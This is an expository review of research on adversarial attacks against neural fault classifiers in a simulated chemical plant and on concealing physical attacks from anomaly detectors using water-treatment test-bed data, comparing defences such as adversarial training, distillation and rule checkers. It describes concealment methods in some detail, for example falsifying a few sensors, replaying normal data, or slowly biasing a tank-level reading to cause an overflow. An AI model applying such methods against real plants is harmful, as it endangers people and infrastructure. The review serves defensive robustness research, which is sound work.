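The simulated plant makes two products from four reactants. The dataset contains 100 runs for each of 28 faults, and every run passes smoothly from normal operation to the faulty state over 2,000 time steps. Each step has 52 values. According to *Learning the Non-linearity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which uses the same simulation, 41 of these are process measurements and 11 are quantities the controllers adjust. A model takes a window of 32 steps (1,664 inputs) and classifies it as normal operation or one of the 28 faults.

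The simplest of the three models, a multilayer perceptron, treats the window as one long list of numbers. The recurrent network reads the time steps in order and carries information forward, while the convolutional network slides small filters along the time axis. The perceptron has about 3.5 million adjustable weights, compared with 205,000 for the recurrent network and 152,000 for the convolutional network. Their accuracies on clean data are nearly the same, at 0.89, 0.91 and 0.90 respectively.

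Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15 because earlier researchers had found that these cause no observable change in the data's mean or variance. Pozdnyakov and colleagues kept all 28 faults, so their models had to distinguish some conditions that look almost identical.

The researchers rescaled every value to a standard deviation of 1 and let the attacker change all 1,664 inputs by up to ε each, with ε ranging from 0 to 0.30. If a thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C, ε = 0.30 allows an error of 0.6 °C and ε = 0.015 allows 0.03 °C, which is less than the measurement error of most industrial thermometers.

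### From random noise to repeated steps

The simplest of the six attacks moves every input value up or down by ε at random and requires no knowledge of the model. In the others, the attacker chooses the direction of each change. Most use the loss L(x, y), a number that is small when the model gives the correct label y a high probability for the input x. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, and the attacker raises it by adjusting the input while the weights stay fixed.

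The gradient ∇ₓL lists how quickly the loss changes with each input. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

If a reading is 0.400 and ε is 0.015, the altered reading is 0.415 if the gradient is positive and 0.385 if it is negative. For a linear model, this change is exactly the worst case in the linear bound. A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so a single long step can overshoot the region where the model misclassifies the input.

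Projected gradient descent therefore takes several shorter steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. *GENADA* (2026), a work on attacks against time-series models, writes the rule as

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Clip(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α × sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y))),

starting from the true input x⁽⁰⁾ = x. Here α is the size of each step, and Clip moves any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the edge of the permitted range. With T steps, α has to be at least ε/T, since otherwise the attack could never use its full budget.

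Both methods are white-box attacks because they need the model's gradients. For a black-box attack, Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained a substitute perceptron on the model's inputs and outputs, then used the perceptron's gradients to compute a single-step perturbation.

The remaining two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, are white-box methods that look for a change just large enough to alter the model's diagnosis. The researchers capped these changes at ε so that all six attacks had the same limit.

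### How far accuracy fell

For the unprotected perceptron, Pozdnyakov and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Attack | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.12 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Single step | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Repeated steps | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Single step through a substitute | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

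A single gradient step of size ε = 0.015 cuts accuracy from 0.89 to 0.60, while noise of the same size does not reduce it. Noise has to be about seven times larger to lower accuracy as much.

By ε = 0.30, random noise is almost as harmful as the single-step attack. The rescaling may explain this. If the standard deviations were computed from faulty runs as well as normal ones, a sensor that reacts strongly to some fault has a large standard deviation, and 0.3 of it can be much more than the sensor's ordinary fluctuation. Even random noise of that size would mask the weaker faults.

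The single-step attack also understates how vulnerable the perceptron is. From ε = 0.12 upwards, the black-box attack through a substitute model does more damage than the white-box single step, although it uses less information. A white-box attacker could train a substitute too, so a model's accuracy under the strongest white-box attack can't be higher than under a black-box attack with the same budget. The perceptron is probably so confident about many windows that its loss gradient is close to zero and gives the attacker little guidance. The Carlini-Wagner attack does not depend on the loss in this way and lowers accuracy to 0.24. The published DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner figures for this model are identical at every ε, which might be a copying error, but the substitute attack shows the perceptron's vulnerability without relying on either set.

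The other two networks did no better. Under the single-step attack, the recurrent network fell to 0.55 at ε = 0.015 and 0.30 at ε = 0.30, while the convolutional network fell to 0.57 and 0.31.

The benchmark does not separate missed faults, misidentified faults and false alarms, so it is unclear from these figures what the operators would have seen.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues consider the attack through a substitute model the easiest to carry out and potentially the most dangerous. It came close to the single-step white-box attack on all three models, but their substitute could learn from a dataset in which every fault occurs in many runs. An intruder who listens in on a working plant would record months of normal operation and perhaps one or two faults. *Robust Adversarial Attacks on Imperfect Deep Neural Networks in Fault Classification* (2024) similarly argues that attackers of industrial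 fault classifiers have difficulty obtaining data that is plentiful and varied enough to train an accurate substitute. An attacker who stole the plant's training data, or bought the same simulator, would not have this problem.

### Training on adversarial inputs

Adversarial training adds a second term to the loss:

L(x, y) + λ × L(x′, y),

where x′ is an adversarial input made from x, and λ sets how much weight it gets. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used equal amounts of normal and altered data. For this and every other defence, they first tried out settings on the convolutional network, the fastest to run, and then applied the chosen setting to all three networks.

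They began by training the network on single-step inputs at ε = 0.1. Clean accuracy stayed at 0.90, but the network resisted only attacks of about that strength, and attacks with ε = 0.05 or ε = 0.2 still succeeded. It is surprising that a weaker attack works where a stronger one fails, possibly because single-step training inputs differ from the originals by exactly 0.1 in almost every value. A network can learn to recognise that pattern and correct for it without becoming less sensitive to other changes.

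*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021) had reported a more hopeful result with maintenance data. After the researchers altered 20% of the training data with single-step attacks at ε = 0.03, their models did better at every attack strength tested. This is compatible with the later benchmark's finding, because a model can improve at every strength and still make too many errors at most of them. But the benchmark shows that a plant can't count on protection beyond the strength used in training.

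Drawing ε at random from the whole range up to 0.3 for each training example closed the gap but sharply lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy, to 0.78 with single-step inputs and 0.77 with repeated-step inputs. Training with repeated-step inputs at ε = 0.1 alone also lowered it to 0.78. For the final comparison, the researchers used repeated-step inputs with ε drawn from the whole range. The convolutional network then kept an accuracy of at least 0.72 under all six attacks at every ε. The perceptron and the recurrent network did about as well, with minimums of 0.71 and 0.72.

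A plant would pay for this protection every day, since the share of wrong verdicts on untampered data rises from 10% to 23%. Without the defence, the most damaging attack at ε = 0.30 leaves the convolutional network at 0.19, so the defence gains 53 points during such an attack and loses 13 at all other times. It improves average accuracy only if attacks affect more than

0.13 / (0.13 + 0.53) ≈ 20%

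of all windows, and no plant expects that. The case for it must be that an error during an attack costs far more than an ordinary one. If it costs 100 times as much, attacks on about 0.25% of windows would justify the defence. This calculation treats all other errors as equally costly, and a plant that could not tolerate more missed faults in ordinary operation would need a higher figure.

### Cleaning and rounding the readings

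Two of the defences try to remove the attacker's changes before the data reaches the model. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Pozdnyakov and colleagues added noise to the data and trained a simple autoencoder to recover the original by minimising the sum of absolute differences between its output and the original. The reconstruction is then the input to the fault-diagnosis model, which also has to be trained on reconstructions. The convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 0.75 when trained on the original data and 0.77 when trained on the autoencoder's output.

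The autoencoder lowers clean accuracy as much as broad adversarial training does and protects less well against strong attacks. At ε = 0.30, the attack through a substitute model reduced the accuracy of all three protected networks to between 0.51 and 0.53. The autoencoder worked better against weak attacks, with accuracy of at least 0.74 under every attack at ε = 0.06. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used only linear layers in their autoencoder and expect more advanced designs to work better. They also note that the vulnerability of autoencoders themselves needs study. An autoencoder is another neural network, so an attacker who knows of it can calculate gradients through both networks together.

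Quantisation rounds each value to the nearest point on a fixed grid. If a grid of 32 points runs from −4 to 4 standard deviations, the points are about 0.26 apart. A change of 0.015 then leaves roughly 94% of the rounded values unchanged. The other 6% jump by 0.26 because the original values were near the midpoint between two grid points. A change of 0.30 or more moves every rounded value by at least one point, so rounding no longer blocks it.

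With 32 grid points, the perceptron's accuracy under the single-step attack was 0.82 at ε = 0.015, 0.63 at ε = 0.06 and 0.19 at ε = 0.30, where the unprotected model scored 0.46. A coarser grid absorbs larger changes but also erases small faults. The convolutional network's accuracy on unattacked data fell from 0.90 with 256 grid points to 0.82 with 32 and 0.76 with four.

Quantisation looked far better against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which left the perceptron at 0.82 at every ε. That attack searches for a change just large enough to alter the diagnosis, which rounding can easily undo. Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which disrupts any attack that calculates gradients through it. An attacker who knew about the rounding could aim for a point further past the decision boundary or ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient, so the 0.82 is evidence only about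 the version of the attack that was tested.

*AADMIP*, by the same researchers (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues), describes a software tool that lets engineers run such comparisons on their own models. It has separate modules for datasets, diagnosis models, attacks, defences and an interactive display that shows original and altered readings side by side. It includes two versions of the Tennessee Eastman data and vibration recordings from an electromechanical drive, and users can add data from their own plant. As an example, the researchers compared defences under the Carlini-Wagner attack and concluded that quantisation is best at nearly all strengths, with adversarial training ahead only near ε = 0.1. Their own benchmark results contradict this advice for attacks that use a single gradient step. Since the tool makes it easy to try several attacks, engineers who use it should judge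 each defence by its worst result.

### Smoother models and hidden gradients

Gradient regularisation changes how the model is trained rather than changing its inputs. Training moves each input a tiny distance h in the direction that raises the loss, and adds a penalty proportional to the squared change in the model's output. This favours models whose output changes slowly as the input changes.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues set h to 0.001, measured as a Euclidean distance. An attack that changes all 1,664 inputs by 0.015 moves the window by 0.015 × √1,664 = 0.61, about 600 times h, so the training controls the model's behaviour only very close to each window. It still kept the convolutional network's accuracy at 0.79 or higher under all six attacks at ε = 0.015. At ε = 0.09, the single-step attack reduced accuracy to 0.41, the same as without the defence, and at ε = 0.30 the Carlini-Wagner attack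 reduced it to 0.05, compared with 0.19 for the unprotected network. The method did help against random noise. *AADMIP* calls it suitable for the convolutional network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.05, though the settings may have differed.

Defensive distillation trains a second network, the student, to imitate the first, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of plain labels, and a temperature T makes these probabilities less extreme:

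pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is the network's raw score for fault i. With two faults and scores of 10 and 5, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 1, but 51% and 49% at T = 100, the value used in the benchmark.

Distillation was the most effective defence against gradient attacks. Under the single-step attack at ε = 0.30, the distilled perceptron kept an accuracy of 0.88 and the distilled convolutional network 0.87, and repeated steps did hardly more damage. Distillation also didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on clean data. But an attack using a substitute model reduced the distilled perceptron's accuracy to 0.57 at ε = 0.015 and 0.31 at ε = 0.30, no better than without a defence. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced it to 0.24.

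Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe distillation as gradient masking, meaning that it hides the gradient an attacker would follow but leaves the model's errors in place. Engineers usually train the student at a high temperature and then run it at T = 1. A probability of 99.3% at T = 100 requires scores that differ by 500. At T = 1, the same scores give the less likely fault a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so the single-step formula leaves the readings unchanged. Inputs that fool the model still exist nearby. The gradients of a substitute network point towards them, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for them in a different way.

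### Training on rounded data

Single defences either lowered clean accuracy too much or failed against some attacks, so Pozdnyakov and colleagues combined two. They made single-step adversarial inputs at ε = 0.1, rounded them, and trained the model on the result. They reasoned that rounding weakens the adversarial inputs, so the model can learn from them without losing as much of its ability to recognise real faults. The convolutional network's clean accuracy was 0.79 when values were rounded to 32 grid points and rose to 0.89 with 256, almost the same as without any defence.

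For the convolutional network, the seven variants compare as follows. The two approximate clean accuracies are estimates from the results with the weakest noise.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Single step, ε = 0.30 | Worst of six attacks, ε = 0.06 | Worst of six attacks, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
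| Quantisation | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Gradient regularisation | about 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Distillation | about 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Adversarial training on rounded data | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

Distillation ranks first against the single-step attack alone, but near the bottom when the attacker can choose the method. An attacker could also choose a different method for each window, so the true worst case is lower than the last two columns show.

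The combination loses almost nothing on clean data and does well against five of the six attacks. It is weakest against the repeated-step attack, which reduces the convolutional network to 0.68 at ε = 0.06 and to 0.42 at ε = 0.30. Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe this as a weakness at large ε only. This is fair for the convolutional network, but the perceptron with the same defence fell to 0.54 at ε = 0.06, and the attack through a substitute left it at 0.55. The researchers had chosen the defence's settings on the convolutional network, and the protection carried over only partly to the perceptron.

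Another warning sign is that the convolutional network's accuracy against the substitute rose from 0.70 at ε = 0.03 to 0.74 at ε = 0.12. Real protection cannot improve as ε grows, because an attacker allowed the larger change can also make the smaller one. The larger changes were probably close to the pattern the network had learned to recognise at ε = 0.1. An attacker who knew of the defence would avoid that pattern, and none of the published figures for the combination come from an attack designed with that knowledge.

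Broad adversarial training is therefore the only remaining option for plants that need protection against strong attacks. It held up in every test but added 13 errors per 100 untampered windows. The combination is more attractive where weak tampering is the main concern, provided that engineers test it on their own model against attacks that take repeated steps.

### Changing a single reading

All of these attacks alter every input, so the intruder must control the whole data stream. In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) had asked what an attacker could achieve by altering only one variable. Their attack tries each variable in turn and requires only the model's outputs. They tested it on Tennessee Eastman data for 21 of the faults, with about 500 samples of each, and on data on steel-plate surface defects.

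Zhuo and colleagues' models based each classification on a single set of readings and were less accurate than those in the later benchmark. On the Tennessee Eastman data, a neural network reached 75.8% accuracy, while two older methods, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, reached about 57%. The attacks targeted only samples the model had classified correctly. Changing one variable by up to 10% fooled the neural network on 36.5% of these samples, and changing it by up to 20% fooled it on 62.6%. Overall accuracy would therefore fall from 75.8% to about 48% and 28%, respectively. The percentage changes apply to the variable's value after rescaling to a range of 0 to 1, so for a level gauge that covers 0 to 1,000 mm and reads 500 mm, 10% means 50 mm. The older methods were also vulnerable, but somewhat less so.

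When both attacks made changes of the same Euclidean length, changing one variable was about as effective as repeated gradient steps on all variables on the Tennessee Eastman data, and more effective on the steel data. The comparison favours the one-variable attack a little, because gradient-sign attacks are designed for a limit on each value and spread their changes evenly across variables, even when most of them hardly matter. It still shows that protecting most of the sensors may not be enough if the model relies heavily on an unprotected one.

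Faults 15, 16 and 21 were the easiest to disguise and fault 7 was the hardest, which broadly matched how well the model classified them without an attack. Fault 15 is one of the three faults that barely change the data, so an attacker has little to hide. Two variables were much more exploitable than the rest because the model's loss changed steeply with them. A plant could run the same analysis on its own model to decide which sensors to put on protected wiring first.

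Zhuo and colleagues could also readily make the model mistake fault 21 for fault 20, but not the reverse. For fault 4, changing any one of about 31 variables was enough to make the model report fault 11. Both faults affect the inlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water, so that mistake might still send an engineer to the right equipment. A single success rate does not distinguish such mistakes from those that would send the engineer to the wrong equipment.

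Engineers often check plant data by eye on a chart that compresses all variables into two or three dimensions. Zhuo and colleagues made their attack first try changing the variables that move a point least on such a chart. On charts made with principal component analysis, a common method, this reduced the average visible shift of the Tennessee Eastman samples from 0.11 to 0.007, so an operator relying on the chart would have seen nothing unusual.

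Their defence is a narrower form of adversarial training. It alters only the combinations of fault and variable where the model's average gradient is largest (the top half in their experiments). On the Tennessee Eastman data, clean accuracy was 0.63 percentage points higher than with ordinary training and 2.27 points higher than with single-step adversarial training on all variables. On the steel data, the differences were 0.16 and 1.76 points. The researchers suggest that the extra examples sharpen the model's boundaries between faults that are hard to tell apart, without disturbing variables on which it was already reliable.

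Adversarial training therefore doesn't have to cause a 13-point drop. But Zhuo and colleagues defended against a much more limited attacker, who could change only one variable. When that change was large, their defence protected the model less well than ordinary adversarial training did. They did not report how it performs against an attacker who controls several sensors.

### Altering every sensor independently

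In the 2024 benchmark, the attacker can shift each of the 1,664 inputs up or down by ε independently, so the altered readings may violate the plant's material and energy balances. At ε = 0.015, ordinary measurement error would hide the violation. At ε = 0.30, a simple balance calculation might expose it, but the benchmark has no such check. The low accuracies at large ε are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do in a plant that compares its sensors with one another. Measuring the harm an attacker could still do while respecting the balances would require an attack designed with that constraint.

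The formulas don't account for the order in which readings arrive. The attack alters a whole window of 32 steps at once, so the change to the first reading depends on the 31 that follow it, but an intruder at the sensor has to send the first reading before the others exist. Each reading also appears in 32 successive windows, and the best change for one window may be wrong for the next. The attack as tested therefore suits an intruder who can rewrite the data just before the model reads them, including values from earlier steps. Someone who tampers with the instruments would have to find changes that work across many windows, and would probably fool the model less often.

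The benchmark uses stored runs, so an attack cannot change what happens later in a run. Its results therefore cannot show how many consecutive windows an attacker would have to falsify to keep a fault hidden, or what would happen to the reactor in the meantime.

Detection rates on this simulation can be far from those on a real plant, even when no attacker adapts to the defence. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, inserted the same seven kinds of disturbance into Tennessee Eastman data and recordings from a real liquid-sodium test loop, then ran 11 anomaly detectors on both. He set each detector to a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, or roughly three false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds. On the simulator, the better of two neural detectors flagged all readings affected by a slowly drifting sensor and 90% of those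 from a control loop driven towards instability. On the sodium loop, the figures were 10% and 1%. The best of four classical statistical methods flagged every affected reading on both systems for five of the seven disturbances, but its detection rate for an artificial oscillation in the flow fell from 100% on the simulator to 6% on the sodium loop.

These were anomaly detectors, not fault-diagnosis models. The sodium loop also differs from the simulated chemical plant in many ways besides being real, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to simulation. Detectors that ranked high on the simulator tended to rank high on the sodium loop, but Blakely found that the statistical significance of this link depended on how he grouped the results. A defence that does well on Tennessee Eastman data is therefore a reasonable candidate for trials elsewhere, but engineers have to measure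 its accuracy again on their own plant's records.

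## Hidden attacks on anomaly detectors, tested on water-treatment data

An anomaly detector can raise an alarm about an attack that nobody has recorded before, so an intruder who wants to overflow a tank must also avoid triggering the detector until the damage is done. From 2019 onwards, several research groups measured how hard this is, using recordings from the SWaT and WADI test beds and the simulated BATADAL network. One group concluded that the laws of physics protect these detectors, but two others suppressed most of the alarms.

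### From residuals to alarms

A prediction-based detector takes a stretch of past readings and forecasts the next ones. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, used a convolutional network for this. They divided each sensor's residual by the largest residual that the same sensor had produced on the training data, then took the worst sensor:

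Rₜ = maxᵢ (|rₜ,ᵢ| / largest training residual of sensor i).

If a level gauge's reading was never more than 5 mm from its predicted value during training, a residual of 15 mm gives R = 3. The alarm sounds only when R stays above a threshold for a set number of time steps, so a brief glitch does not trigger it. The researchers chose the threshold and the number of time steps together, making them as low as possible without exceeding a permitted number of false alarms on normal data.

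A reconstruction-based detector doesn't need to forecast. It passes the readings through an autoencoder, which can accurately rebuild only combinations that resemble the training data. If a tank fills while its inlet valve is shut, the rebuilt values differ from the measured ones. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a detector that averages the squared residuals d over all n sensors:

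E = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n.

It raises an alarm when the recent average of E exceeds a threshold, which its designers set at the 99.5th percentile of the training data.

Averaging dilutes a large error in one sensor. With 82 sensors, a residual of half the range in one of them adds 0.25/82, or about 0.003, to E, as much as a residual of 5.5% of the range in every sensor. Averaging also lets an attacker bring E below the threshold by shrinking the few largest residuals. Using only the largest residual avoids this, but one noisy sensor can then cause all the false alarms.

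Neither approach depends on a neural network. On SWaT, Kravchik and Shabtai got an F1 of 0.88 with principal component analysis, which is linear, and 0.87 with their convolutional network. They suggest that many relations between SWaT's variables are linear.

### One false reading for both controller and detector

How hard it is to hide a physical manipulation depends largely on whether the controller and the detector receive the same data.

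The water tank's PLC starts the drain pump at 800 mm. An intruder who has replaced the level gauge must report less than 800 mm to keep the pump off, and the detector receives the same reading. If the gauge keeps reporting 790 mm, a running total exposes it as quickly as it did the stuck sensor. Reporting the true level would remove the residual, but the pump would then start and the attack would fail.

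Kravchik and Shabtai assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector, including its weights, could falsify several sensors and could prepare the readings in advance, but had to send the same false values to both the PLC and the detector. They took 18 SWaT attacks that relied on falsified sensors and used gradients to look for versions that would raise no alarm. Because each reading appears in several overlapping windows and influences later predictions, they calculated the gradients through the whole sequence at once.

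In one of the recorded attacks, the level gauge on the third-stage tank reads far too high, so the tank runs too low. When the detector modelled only this gauge, the search found readings that stayed falsely high without raising an alarm. When the detector also modelled a second variable, the search pushed the false level back towards values that would no longer empty the tank. Autoencoders gave the same result. In an attack on a flow meter, the search failed even against a detector that modelled a single variable, and when the researchers limited the change to 0.05, it failed in every experiment. They concluded that operators can trust the decisions of such detectors, because physics, the continuity of signals and the PLC's logic constrain an attacker too tightly.

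The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The published algorithm searches for readings with a small enough residual but does not also require the attack to keep its physical effect, so the failures may be partly due to its search method. An attacker can instead maximize harm while staying below the alarm threshold, as Ghafouri and colleagues did on the Tennessee Eastman simulation.

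A patient attacker can also use the slow build-up of errors that Urbina and colleagues described. If the tank's detector ignores residuals of up to 0.5 mm a minute, the attacker can report a rise of 1.5 mm a minute when the level is really rising by 2 mm. Starting from 500 mm, the reported level reaches 800 mm after 200 minutes and the pump starts, but the real level is 900 mm. If the attacker continues, the tank overflows before the end of the next filling. Checking the readings against the tank's physics slows the attack and gives staff several hours to notice it, but does not prevent it.

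### False data for the detector alone

The attacker's task is easier if the detector receives its own copy of the data. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, assumed an intruder who carries out a physical attack on SWaT and separately alters the readings that the detector receives from some sensors. These false readings only have to look normal to the detector, because they don't also have to deceive a PLC.

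The detector was a recurrent network that predicted the next reading of every variable and kept running totals of the prediction errors. One version monitored 12 flow and level sensors, and the other added pumps and valves, for 26 variables in total. The researchers set the alarm thresholds on data free of the after-effects that some attacks leave, which made the detector harder to fool. Their attacker knew the model, the thresholds and the true course of the process, but not the random noise in the sensors. An attack counted as hidden only if it raised no alarm on any variable while it lasted.

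The simplest method sent the detector its own prediction as the next reading, which makes that sensor's residual zero. If other sensors still raised alarms, the researchers adjusted the false readings over the whole attack until every running total stayed below its threshold. If that failed, they added another sensor to the attack.

| | 12 continuous sensors | 26 sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
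| Attacks detected without concealment | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
| Detected attacks that concealment hid | 23 | 27 |
| Average number of falsified variables | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Hidden attacks that also fooled a retrained detector | 18 of 23 | 15 of 27 |

In one attack that drains a tank, four variables raised alarms, and falsifying only the third-stage level gauge silenced all four. The network uses that level to predict the others, so a suitable false level shifts the predictions towards the untouched sensors' readings. An attacker who knows the model can therefore exploit the same relations between sensors that help a detector spot contradictions. However, hiding attacks that set off alarms on six or more of the continuous sensors required falsifying 5.63 sensors on average, compared with 1.4 for the rest.

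All three failures came from sensor noise that the attacker couldn't predict. The retrained detector had the same design and training data as the original, but 12 of the 27 attacks on the larger set of variables no longer worked against it. A plant can expose some prepared attacks by retraining its model and keeping the new version secret, though more than half of the attacks still worked in this test.

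Both groups that used SWaT also had trouble with drift. Some chemical readings in the attack recording differ from those in the normal recording even when no attack is under way. These differences would have caused constant false alarms. Zizzo and colleagues left out the chemical sensors, and Kravchik and Shabtai used a statistical test to remove variables whose distributions had changed. Removing variables also leaves the attacker fewer readings to keep consistent.

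### Limits on sensors and values

Erba and colleagues also placed their attacker between the PLCs and the supervisory system, but varied how many readings the attacker could alter. They used WADI and a new simulation of the BATADAL attacks, because the published BATADAL data already contain manual concealment. Without concealment, their autoencoder had a recall of 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

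The study compared three methods of hiding an attack from the detector. A replay attack substitutes readings from the same time on an earlier day. A white-box search takes the sensor with the largest residual, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, and repeats this until the detector classifies the data as normal or the search reaches its limit on attempts. In the black-box method, the attacker trains an autoencoder on intercepted normal data and uses it to turn abnormal readings into similar ones that look normal. The method then rounds pump and valve states to permitted values and corrects inconsistent readings, for example by setting the speed of a stopped pump to zero. The black-box attacker never queries the detector, so there are no failed attempts that could reveal the attack.

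On WADI, the detector's recall changed as follows:

| Readings the attacker can alter | Replay | White-box search | Black-box autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Those connected to one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replay works well if the attacker controls every reading, because the detector then receives a genuine record of a normal day. If the attacker replays only 30 readings, they conflict with the other 52 and recall rises above its original value. On BATADAL, replaying 25 of the 43 readings raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94. Protecting even a modest share of a plant's sensors can therefore help, but only against attackers who merely replay old data. The white-box search needed to alter just four sensors. These were a best case for the attacker, since the researchers chose the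 four that the search had altered most often when it could alter all of them, but an attacker confined to the sensors of a single PLC did equally well.

The black-box method also worked against other detectors. When it altered all 43 BATADAL readings, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for a recurrent network and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional one. Choosing a different type of network therefore offers little protection by itself.

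These recall figures are calculated over time steps rather than whole attacks. With a recall of 0.12, a ten-minute attack could still cause more than a minute of alarms, and one alarm may be enough to prompt an operator to check the tank. Zizzo and colleagues applied a stricter standard, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### Why the conclusions differ

| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Zizzo and colleagues | Erba and colleagues |
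|---|---|---|---|
| Data | SWaT | SWaT | BATADAL and WADI |
| False readings go to | PLC and detector | Detector only | Supervisory system and detector |
| Attacker's knowledge | Whole detector and future plant states | Whole detector and future plant states, except noise | Whole detector, or only normal recordings |
| Successful if | No alarm and same physical effect | No alarm at any time | Fewer time steps with an alarm |
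| Result | Failed once the detector modelled two variables | Hid 23 of 24 and 27 of 29 detected attacks | Recall on WADI fell from 0.68 to 0.12 with four sensors |

The results are compatible because the attackers had different access. An attacker who has tampered with a gauge will find it hard to fool a detector that reads the same signal as the PLC, but an attacker who controls the detector's incoming data link may be able to fool it easily. Physics restricts what both attackers can report, but the second can send readings that describe a different, harmless process obeying the same physics.

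Kravchik and Shabtai consider their own attacker more realistic because sensors are often spread over a large area, while the PLC sits in a guarded room. Erba and colleagues, however, note that many industrial devices send data to the supervisory system without authentication, and cite a practical demonstration of an attack on that link. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, set a precedent by replaying normal readings to the operators' system while it sent malicious commands to the equipment. A plant that relies on an anomaly detector should therefore protect the detector's data as carefully as the controller's. Authenticating sensor signals would stop attackers from falsifying them on the network, although Erba and colleagues note that it adds overhead to normal operation.

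Attackers may be able to evade some detectors without keeping the false readings physically consistent. Jia, Wang and colleagues report in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) that Erba and Tippenhauer later evaded three published detectors that learn from plant data without explicit physical equations, using methods such as replacing sensor values with precomputed patterns. If a precomputed pattern is enough to evade a detector, the detector probably makes little use of how the falsified sensor relates to the rest of the plant. Engineers can check for this by feeding the detector physically impossible combinations of readings, such as a rising tank level with no inflow.

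### Simple rules alongside a learned detector

A rule checker tests relations that engineers have written down. It needs no training data and runs inside the PLCs. Jia and colleagues used a set of 23 rules that Adepu and Mathur had derived for SWaT, of which these are examples:

| If | Then | Within |
|---|---|---|
| The raw-water tank is at or below 500 mm | Its inlet valve must be open | 12 seconds |
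| The raw-water tank is at or below 250 mm | Both its outlet pumps must be off | 2 seconds |
| The third-stage tank is at or below 800 mm | At least one of those two pumps must be on | 12 seconds |

Jia and colleagues tested the rules together with a recurrent network that kept running totals of its residuals. Their white-box attacker altered every record with a single gradient step, meant to trigger false alarms during normal operation and suppress alarms during an attack. The step changed sensor values by 1% or 10%. In some tests it also altered the reported states of pumps and valves.

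| Change to SWaT data | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.86 | 89.40% |
| Sensors by 1% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 52.38% |
| Sensors by 10% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 48.78% |
| Sensors by 10%, plus pumps and valves | 0.12 | 0.84 | 28.84% |

Nearly all of the fall from 89.40% to 28.84% came from false alarms, and recall hardly changed. An intruder could use false alarms to make staff distrust the detector, but they would not hide an overflow. The 1% change to sensors alone is more relevant to concealment, because it reduced recall from 0.86 to 0.53.

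The first and last accuracies are also hard to compare because they were measured on different mixes of attack and normal records. After every change, Jia and colleagues used the plant's permitted operating ranges to recalculate which records counted as attacks. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that attacks made up about 60% of the records before any change and only about 11% after the largest one. After that largest change, the detector raised false alarms for roughly 78% of normal records.

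The rule checker caught 88.12% of the altered data in the strongest test, and accuracy with the rules in place was 86.11%. The two defences complement each other because they respond to different changes. A network reacts to many small deviations at once, and an attacker can use its gradients to find the most effective ones, whereas a rule has no gradient to follow. Lowering a reported level from 700 to 693 mm does not affect a rule that applies at 500 mm, but reporting a closed valve as open can break a rule immediately.

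For the same reason, the 88% probably doesn't carry over to attacks that alter only sensor values. Jia and colleagues observed that minor changes to sensors don't affect whether the rules are violated, yet such changes cut the detector's accuracy almost in half. A single rule, which requires two pumps to be off when a chemical analyser reads below 240, accounted for 71.28% of the catches, and the attacks never violated seven of the rules.

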